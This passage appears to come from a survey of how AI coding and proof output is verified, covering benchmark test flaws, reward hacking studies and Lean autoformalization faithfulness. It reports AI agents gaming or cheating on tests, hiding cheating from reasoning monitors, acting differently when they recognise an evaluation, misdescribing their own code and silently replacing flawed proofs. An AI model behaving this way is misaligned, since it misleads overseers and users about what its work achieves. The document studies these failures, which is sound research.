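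If all the repairs that newly passed were correct, each of the 30 best agents would be credited with 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks. Yu's stricter tests lower the scores of the same 30 agents. Each of these corrections reorders nearly the whole ranking, and finding an agent's true score would require applying both at once.

Errors in tests also affect training, where the test result becomes the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, a test rejected correct repairs, and 26.1% of 1,854 accepted repairs were wrong. Among tasks that the starting model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, so apparent difficulty was often bad grading. In one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero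 to seven in eight attempts. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the originals.

Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong repairs made no detectable difference to the trained model. This is weak evidence that false accepts are harmless, because the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 training tasks and the final benchmarks accept wrong repairs too.

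### Rates from different samples

The table gives each study's false accepts, mostly as shares of accepted answers, and its false rejects, mostly as shares of tasks. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a task's tests may still accept most correct answers even if one of them is unfair.

| Study | What the auditors examined | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4's programs for 164 HumanEval problems | 14% of accepted programs | Not measured |
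| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 accepted repairs by 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | 20% of accepted repairs | Not measured |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 accepted repairs, five benchmarks | 34% of accepted repairs | Not measured |
| Xie and colleagues | 20,375 accepted contest programs | 2.9% with one agent, 4.4% with five | Not measured |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 often failed, SWE-bench Verified | Not measured | 59.4% of these tasks had flawed tests or descriptions |
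| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 286 of them closely | 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks had low coverage as the main defect | Roughly 23% to 25% of tasks had another main defect |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 34 tasks with insufficient tests | 156 tasks with unstated or contradictory requirements |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 and 731 tasks of the two benchmarks | Not measured | 23% and 35% of tasks |
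| Siddeeq and colleagues | 1,890 verdicts on 135 Python tasks | 83 verdicts | 87 verdicts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 training tasks and 1,854 accepted repairs | 26% of accepted repairs | 55% of tasks |

Wu and colleagues do not average rates like these, because each depends on which answers the auditors started with and what they counted as an error. The lowest false-accept rate comes from contest problems, where experts wrote the tests and the problem statement determines the correct answer. The high rates mostly come from repairs to large programs, where a few paragraphs describe the repair needed.

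### Who decides that a test is fair

In nearly every audit, engineers or AI models had to read a description and judge what the task required. Running the code could show that a repair returned the submitted date instead of "0-0-0", but not whether returning the date was acceptable. The audits therefore still relied on graders, but to judge the test suite instead of the answer.

The auditors' judgments can also be wrong. The engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 passed every task that a later, larger panel found flawed. Dan's engineers reviewed 200 tasks that AI auditors had flagged and left 45 unchanged because the complaints were unfounded. Zhang and colleagues required each suspected unfair test to reject a real alternative repair. A machine can verify the rejection, but whether the repair was a reasonable reading of the task "remains an LLM judgment". Two of the researchers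 checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed in 33 cases that the task left the matter open.

An audit's result can depend on how it decides that a repair is wrong. Yao and colleagues tried a simpler version of their audit on DeepSWE, in which they ran each test that had exposed one wrong repair on all the other repairs for the same task, without having the second agent review each new failure. The share of accepted repairs judged wrong rose from 43.5% to 64.0%, but the original audit agreed with only about half of these rejections. The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions.

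Developers also tend to trust their own test suites. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) records 28 defects in a suite for checking software that AI agents had rebuilt, including 24 false rejects and 2 false accepts. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. They came to suspect the suite because of signs such as several separately written programs giving the same answer, which differed from the expected one.

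Judging a test still has advantages over judging every answer. A team does it only once, so several reviewers can debate the test at length, and they can do so before seeing any answer that might sway them. Aggarwal and Hu withheld even the reference repair from their AI judges, in case it made other solutions look wrong. When they included it, 5 of 138 flags changed, about as many as when they ran the same judges twice.

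Dan's team replaced part of the judgment with a trial. After one engineer edited a description, another who had never seen the task or its solution wrote a repair from the new text alone. The team kept the edit only if that repair passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the description gave one competent reader enough information to write a passing repair, but not that every correct repair would pass, just as one passing input doesn't show that a program is correct.

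## Experiments with models that optimize against tests

Most of those audits checked finished programs. When developers train a model on test results, or let an agent revise its code until the tests pass, the tests also influence which programs the model writes. A test suite that catches most honest mistakes can then miss far more wrong programs.

The formula for faults that escape random tests assumes that nobody used those tests to choose the program. If an agent sees ten lists and edits its function until it handles all of them, the function could still fail on any number of other lists, so the rule of three gives no bound on its failure rate.

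Training can make this worse, especially on hard tasks. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard task, a model writes one correct program and ten wrong ones that the tests accept. Training rewards all eleven, so the model learns mostly from wrong answers. If the model wrote 600 correct programs in 1,000 attempts at an easy task, and the tests again accepted ten wrong ones, the wrong programs would make up under 2% of those rewarded.

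For any finite set of tests on a sorting function, some wrong programs will pass, and a long enough search may find one. A sound proof kernel doesn't have this problem, however many proofs a model submits.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. A model does this when it reads a test and writes code only to satisfy it. A programmer whose function drops repeated values by mistake but passes a test on [2, 1, 3, 4] hasn't hacked the reward, because the test didn't cover repeated values.

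*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, defines reward hacking similarly, as a special kind of false accept. Ordinary false accepts come from weak tests, while hacking comes from an agent that exploits information it wasn't meant to use. By this definition, a hacked program can even be correct, if the model found the answer instead of working it out. A user might be satisfied with that program, but its pass would be a misleading measure of the model's skill and a harmful training signal.

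*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, uses the term more broadly, to include neglect of qualities nobody measures. Reported rates of reward hacking therefore depend heavily on the definition, and the same program can count as reward hacking or not depending on how the model produced it.

### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 programming tasks. These ranged from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a visible suite, averaging 59 tests, that checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran a hidden suite, averaging 93 tests, that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that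 the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test checks all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and the reference programs pass both suites.

The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

One database passed all its visible tests but 35% of its hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only if the hidden pass rate is high.

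Over about 2,000 runs, nearly every combination of model and agent software came close to a perfect visible score, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

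Code size is still a poor guide to any particular task, because it accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The longest group has only eight tasks, and the researchers ran each of them many times, so the slope depends on far fewer independent cases than there were runs.

Stronger models, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Their visible scores were about the same as those of weaker models, so almost all the difference came from the hidden tests. Even the strongest models had some gap. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened as the agents continued.

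### What the gap measures

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues argue that a genuine agent would pass both suites, so a positive gap shows that the agent is gaming the visible one. But an agent could also produce a gap by trying and failing to build a program whose parts work together. Most of their evidence fits this explanation better.

The researchers read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately, and the features didn't share the information they needed to work together. The researchers say this isn't deliberate hacking. The smaller gaps of stronger models also suggest that the cause is limited ability, since a strong model should be at least as good at gaming a visible test as a weak one.

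They also gave agents visible tests that combined features. If agents were only neglecting untested behavior, this should have removed most of the gap. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop equals about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some agents evidently needed tests for combined features, while others couldn't get the features to work together even with those tests.

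The researchers' last case separates the two explanations more clearly. They tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different suite of over 900 C programs and had never optimized the compiler on SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, because the suite used in development contained only valid ones.

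The visible tests played no part in the work, so nobody could have gamed them. This is ordinary incomplete coverage, although the researchers call it reward hacking. The 14.5-point figure may also make the compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

One SpecBench run was hacking by any definition. An agent working on the C compiler task first produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version, which was not a working compiler, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the run discarded the real compiler and kept the later version because its visible score was higher, and it would have done so whatever the agent had intended.

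An earlier study that the team appended to the paper needs similar care. Its agents tried to speed up routines for graphics chips, and in 73.8% of cases the routine ran faster by itself but did not speed up the AI training it was part of. The researchers label all of these cases as reward hacking, but even an honest improvement to a routine will hardly change the total running time if the routine takes up little of it.

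### Watching how a model gets its passes

The Qwen team trained models to repair real software, with the test result as the reward, and examined how the models passed the tests. It made two changes to the usual training procedure.

The first concerned the tasks. An AI judge explored each one, read the tests, and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Training on the tasks that passed gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The judge made mistakes, though. When the version that also saw the reference repair said that tests matched the instructions, human annotators disagreed about a quarter of the time.

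The second change was a behaviour monitor, which checked the record of each run for suspicious ways of getting information and reduced the reward when it found one. The model's shortcuts changed as it improved, so after each stretch of training an AI reviewer read a sample of runs and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Before this training, most kinds of suspicious behaviour were associated with below-average pass rates, but runs with one kind, found in 4.3% of attempts, passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

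Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, hacked passes (runs that passed the tests but triggered the monitor) fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%. Clean passes, which didn't trigger it, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In their introduction, the researchers attribute these results to both changes, but the figures come from an experiment that compared training with and without the monitor.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Hacked passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Hacked passes, with monitor |
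|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 23.8% | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 20.6% | 50.4% | 0.1% |

The plain test scores, which count both clean and hacked passes, fell on all three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the unmonitored model's passes were hacked.

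The drop to 0.56% is less certain than it looks, because the monitor that penalized the model during training also decided which passes were clean. Passes that used a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. The monitor could also undercount real solutions, if some flagged runs would have solved the task without the suspicious step. An outside check, such as engineers reading a sample of the clean passes, would help show how much of the 20-point rise is real.

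Both changes bring back model judgment, but it is less affected by how an answer is presented than an ordinary grader is. The quality judge reads tasks before any answer exists, so a confident answer can't sway it. The monitor works from commands, network access, edited files and the final code, most of which the model can't make more convincing with a reassuring tone.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

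A simpler way to separate hacking from honest failure is to give agents a task with a wrong test that every correct program fails. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The instructions always forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

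In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' submissions, and 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The agents given the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since few agents working alone had cheated in the first experiment.

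The sentence only described how the system decided what to accept, which any programmer working with automatic tests already knows. The rule against cheating still applied.

With some models, agents usually cheated once their record contained a colleague's cheat marked as accepted. For three OpenAI models, the table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
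|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, which shows that an impossible test doesn't force a model to cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test.

Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The 172 agents that then saw a cheat nearly always saw it marked as rejected, but 59 of them cheated too. The rejected code still showed them something that would pass the test. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

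Agents don't seem to need repeated failures before they cheat. *Truthgate* (2026) examined 360 runs on impossible tasks, of which 55 ended in cheating. Half of the cheats came by the model's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 came before the agent had run any tests. A streak of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. This analysis is exploratory because the researchers planned it after the runs. It suggests that many agents spot the impossible test by reading it and go straight to a shortcut.

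These rates apply to tasks designed so that honest solutions fail the tests, and they would be much too high as estimates for ordinary work. But such tasks also arise by accident. The audits of SWE-bench found many tests that reject correct repairs, and a developer who trains a model on such a test rewards only attempts that pass it some other way.

### Cheating rates across models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own safety tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports reward hacking for 20 models as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

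Gray Swan's definition covers much more than passing tests. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The 62.8% therefore doesn't measure what share of wrong programs would get past a test suite. The tracker does show that models facing the same scenarios differ enormously, even when they come from one company, so a cheating rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

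Some of this variation may come from training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the check in 0.6% of cases, while a variant trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Comparing models within one family is more informative than comparing models from different companies, but this is a single pair.

A low rate of cheating might also mean that a model recognizes the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes two days of tentative experiments with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added line explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

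In the post, peralice also describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and finding the model's account of its work so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the model had described its own code incorrectly.

Cheating is therefore also hard to detect. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, note that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to identify reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. They instead plant loopholes in the tasks so that software can recognize when an agent uses them. Even in experiments where cheating is unusually easy to define, Vaid used AI models to check what a detection program had flagged. In the first experiment 22% of the program's flags were wrong, though after a revision it was almost always right.

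### Training against tests or against graders

None of these studies trained one copy of a model against tests and another against graders, so any comparison must rely on separate experiments. Those experiments suggest that as a model optimizes against them, graders become unreliable gradually and sooner than tests do, while tests tend to fail abruptly.

A model trained on a grader's verdicts can start exploiting the grader's weaknesses almost immediately. GPT-4o accepted 37% of wrong programs even without flattering cues, so many wrong answers would earn a reward from the start. Answers also vary in tone and length, so training can reinforce whichever tone or length is rewarded slightly more often. When the Qwen team trained a model to write web pages using rewards from AI judges that didn't operate the pages, the model learned to write longer and longer code.

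*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes something similar in agents that revise their own instructions to raise a score. Changes with no real content raised the score without breaking any rules because they matched the AI judge's phrasing. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. The evidence on human graders is weaker, since a corrected run didn't reproduce the 2024 finding that training on human approval makes models more misleading.

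With a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit that almost works against a test earns nothing. The model has to find a complete exploit by chance, but it can then earn the reward every time. In the Qwen team's training without a monitor, test pass rates could stay high while clean passes fell sharply late in the run. SpecBench's C compiler task shows the same jump within one task, with the pass rate on hidden tests falling from 43% to zero as the pass rate on visible tests rose to 97%.

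Tests are easier to repair than graders after such a failure. Once developers know of an exploit, they can fix the tests and rerun them on every stored program. The graders of mathematical proofs hardly changed how they graded when researchers gave them stricter instructions.

But a grader can sometimes catch cheating that a test misses. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats that the visible tests had accepted, so requiring programs to pass both the tests and the review would have stopped nearly all of them. The reviewer might have caught far fewer if the agents had been trained against it. Vaid cites earlier experiments in which a monitor read models' written reasoning and its verdict counted toward their reward. Under strong optimization, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A reviewer will probably stay useful for longer if developers use its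 verdicts only to decide what to accept, not as part of the training reward.

Fresh inputs also make tests harder to exploit. A property-based test can generate new lists on every run, so a model can't tailor a sorting function to them in advance. A model can still exploit a weak rule, such as one that checks only whether the input and output contain the same set of values.

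## Studies of whether formal statements mean what was intended

A sound kernel never accepts a false theorem, but a model can still prove a theorem other than the intended one. This risk grows as AI models write the formal statements as well as the proofs. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, and a formal statement is faithful if it means what the original author meant.

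### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) starts from a standard theorem of calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. The paper gives three Lean versions of the theorem, and this is the correct one.

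```lean
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that some point *x* in the set *K* has a value at least as large as the value at every other point *y*.

Version B leaves out `(hne : K.Nonempty)`, the assumption that *K* contains at least one point. This makes the statement false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Version C keeps every assumption but swaps the quantifiers in the last line, which becomes `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This means only that for each point *y* in *K*, some point in *K* has a value at least as large. Choosing *x* = *y* always satisfies this, so version C is true for every function, whether or not it has a maximum.

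Lean accepts all three as well-formed. Version B is too strong, like the faulty Fermat statement, so somebody will probably find the mistake. Version C is too weak, and an AI model will prove it in seconds and may report that it has proved the extreme value theorem.

Version B is a word-for-word translation of the English sentence, which also leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty. Mathematicians assume this condition without noticing, so a faithful translator has to know the subject's unwritten conventions. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

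### Translations that compile and translations that are right

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. The researchers had no answer key, because the books have no official Lean versions and a statement can have several faithful translations. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

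| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with search, a drafting model and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers ran the last two models later, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge.

A human expert read 70 of the agent's translations that both judges had accepted and agreed with the judges on 67. Three human reviewers, who didn't know the judges' verdicts, read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges had rejected. A majority of the reviewers found 54 of these wrong. So at least 24% of the 227 statements ended up as Lean code that compiled but meant something else.

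In one example, the textbook states that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity. The reviewers disagreed widely about this translation, giving it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

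Access to Lean's error messages caused much of the gap. It raised the share of translations that compiled by an average of 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted by only 27. An agent that keeps editing until Lean stops reporting errors can lose the intended meaning, much as an agent can fit its code to a visible test. The judges accepted 83% of the translations that the agent finished in one or two steps, but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements also take more steps, so a long run is a good reason to check a translation but weaker evidence that the editing spoiled it.

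The newer models made far fewer errors, so a rejection was less likely to mean that a translation was wrong. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these, with Lean available to test doubtful points, and found only four real translation errors. However, Claude was partly reviewing its own work, and the same review had missed about one in six errors on cases that people had already labelled. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent, which is evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer.

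Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the translations the judge rejects will be unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure falls to 8%, because there are many more faithful translations to reject by mistake. A judge that was useful for an earlier, weaker translator can therefore make a much better one look worse than it is.

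Nobody reviewed the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so their true error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Finding every defect

A judge that rejects a bad translation may still miss some of its errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called FaithAlign to measure this. Four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months on 460 pairs of statements, marking which English phrase corresponded to which part of the Lean code and whether the two agreed. The benchmark also gives models the earlier definitions that each statement relies on.

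The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, gave the correct overall verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When an item had exactly two, it usually found one, so fixing only the defect it reported would often leave another.

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the context is missing. In one example, a linear algebra textbook states early on that its vector spaces may use real or complex numbers, but a later theorem doesn't repeat this. A well-known set of expert-written Lean statements included the theorem for complex numbers only, omitting the real case, and other experts later corrected it. Without the earlier page, a reader couldn't tell whether the complex-only version was right.

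The researchers removed context needed for a verdict from 85 items, so the correct answer was that the question couldn't be settled. GPT-6 Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. The model could handle the mathematics, since it judged both possible readings correctly for 96.9% of these items when the researchers spelled out each one. Its errors came from treating one reading as the only one.

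### Translators that correct the proof

Translating a whole written proof into Lean can show whether the proof is right only if the translation keeps the proof's mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven AI systems by making small changes to written proofs of competition problems. In one proof, they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and one system still translated the line as 4 = 2².

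When the researchers changed a number or symbol in a proof, the five systems that were general models or built to find proofs kept the change in an average of only 6.3% of the cases where it was possible to tell. Two systems built specifically to translate proofs kept it in 41.8% and 26.1% of cases, so they also restored the original more often than not. When the researchers deleted the reasons for a step and left only its conclusion, most systems supplied new reasons instead of leaving a visible gap.

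This is partly due to the instructions, which were to write Lean code that compiles. A false step can't compile, although a system could still have marked it with `sorry`. An AI judge assigned these labels, though for changed numbers and symbols it mostly had to identify which value appeared in the output. A second AI judge and a manual check broadly supported its verdicts on a related task.

Changes to the theorem itself are more worrying for anyone who relies on the statement. Most systems followed these changes more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original theorem in 73% to 86% of the cases where its choice was clear. Someone whose theorem differs slightly from a famous one could receive a valid proof of the famous one instead.

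The wording of a problem can affect the translator as well as the grader. When Gui and colleagues paraphrased the English text of one set of problems without changing the mathematics, the share that one model translated correctly rose from 1.2% to 12.7%, while another model's share fell from 21.3% to 17.6%.

### Four ways to check a formal statement

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several checks on a large collection of Lean statements, many of which they had altered in known ways, such as by dropping an assumption. The table gives the share of altered statements each check caught while wrongly flagging about 3% of the good ones (2% for compiling).

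| Check | Altered statements caught |
|---|---|
| Does the statement compile? | 11.4% |
| Can a program prove it? | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask an AI judge | 63.3% |
| Test its expected consequences | 89.6% |

**Proving equivalence to a reference.** If an expert has already written a Lean version to serve as a reference, software can try to prove that the new statement and the reference imply each other. Any two provable statements pass the simplest form of this check, even if they mean different things. For example, Lean can prove that version A of the extreme value theorem holds if and only if version C does, by proving each one separately. Stricter tools therefore require each proof to actually use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues used such a tool to compare 183 pairs of translations that the AI judges had accepted, and it proved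 113 equivalent. It couldn't settle the other 70, and a failed search for a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. The reference can also be wrong, as the complex-only theorem was.

One way to check a Lean statement is to have a model translate it back into English, then have someone compare the result with the original. Errors in the translation back can hide errors in the Lean statement. For example, a model that recognizes the assumptions of the extreme value theorem in version C might describe that theorem instead of what version C states. The comparison also needs a reader who can judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing.

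Asking an AI judge whether a formal statement means what was intended takes little effort and needs no reference, but the judge can miss defects, reject unusual but correct versions, or fill in missing context without reporting it.

**Testing consequences.** In their own method, Mohammad and Sheikh ask a model to list facts that should follow from the theorem and others that shouldn't, then have Lean try to derive them from the formal statement. This resembles testing a program with chosen inputs. The results agreed with experts' labels on real AI translations almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. The method is expensive, however, and is limited by the same logical problem as equivalence. A fact that Lean can prove unaided will seem to follow from any statement, including version C, so the test needs facts that are easy to derive from the right theorem and hard to derive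 without it.

The method also passed as faithful a Lean version that changed a theorem about groups into one about monoids. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, in which every element has an inverse, while elements of a monoid needn't have inverses. The original theorem stated that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity element to the identity, then it sends different elements to different results. A separate check of the types involved flagged the change. Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a matter of convention, but it seems more serious, because if the Lean version really covers all monoids, it is false. For example, the natural numbers under addition can be mapped to the set {0, 1}, where combining two elements means taking the larger, by sending 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. This map preserves structure and sends only 0 to 0, yet it sends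 both 1 and 2 to 1.

### Does a formal proof still need a judge?

Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that only the formal statement should need judging. Once somebody has translated a theorem faithfully, he writes, an AI agent can look for a formal proof and Lean's kernel can check it without anyone's opinion, but no formal check can decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. He criticizes QEDBENCH, the benchmark in which experts and AI models graded written proofs, for measuring something that Lean does automatically.

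He attributes the designers' decision not to use Lean for the benchmark to the cost of annotation. They also worried that a model would prove the wrong theorem, which is the problem Miranda wants people to study. In addition, they were measuring whether a written argument works, which Lean doesn't replace. A teacher reading homework or a referee reading a journal article needs to know this even if the theorem is true.

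Miranda's proposal suits program verification better, because there people mostly want the program to be correct and care less about reading the proof. The formal statement is then a specification, and VeriBench, a benchmark he cites, tests whether AI agents can write one that covers everything a program must do. He says that so far they mostly can't. This is weak evidence about how often agents fail, because he gives no figures and models have improved since he wrote in June 2026. The task is probably harder than translating a textbook. Someone translating the extreme value theorem can check the result against the book, but a request for a program, like the request for a sorting function, often leaves out the obvious conditions.

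### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's code repository, the Lean theorems establish that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A second theorem covers fluids that repeat periodically in space. These results are alternatives (C) and (D) in the problem's official description. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument.

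Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but dispute that it verifies the paper OpenAI published alongside it. They argue, with two detailed examples, that the Lean proof is a different proof from the one in the paper. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

One comes from Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds the size of that function. To control the unknown function and its first *m* derivatives, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the known function. The corresponding Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs break the known function into waves and add up the contributions, but the paper needs only a sum whose terms shrink like 1/*k*³, while the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires an extra derivative.

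The other is a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two flows within a region. The Lean version also uses the size of that difference's derivatives, and it proves its bound differently. Neither bound is a simple substitute for the other.

These differences don't affect the theorem, because Lean checked every step its proof uses. In the first case, the known function has derivatives of every order, so the proof can use one more. But the differences matter to a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate. The closest Lean result is weaker, so that mathematician would have to check the estimate in the usual way.

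In the illustrations, GPT-6 Astra finds both mismatches after the researchers tell it they are concerned about the translation. Because that prompt is leading, the model's agreement is weak evidence on its own. The main evidence is the comparison of the formulas, which readers can repeat from the printed Lean code.

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. If success is measured only by whether the code compiles, a system can replace a broken argument, and must do so to succeed. Gui and colleagues measured the same behaviour across seven systems.

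No direct reply to Bastounis and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Other mathematicians have treated the result as settled. Hales lists it among the theorems that people have formalized, and Quanta Magazine quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, as thrilled that it was solved, but neither is a defence of OpenAI's written paper. OpenAI also promises less in its repository than Bastounis and colleagues test, since it offers formalizations of "the results" in the paper and then lists the main theorems. Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, describes OpenAI's solution as written in Lean. On that view, the paper explains the proof, and an error in the paper would mislead readers without casting doubt on the theorem.

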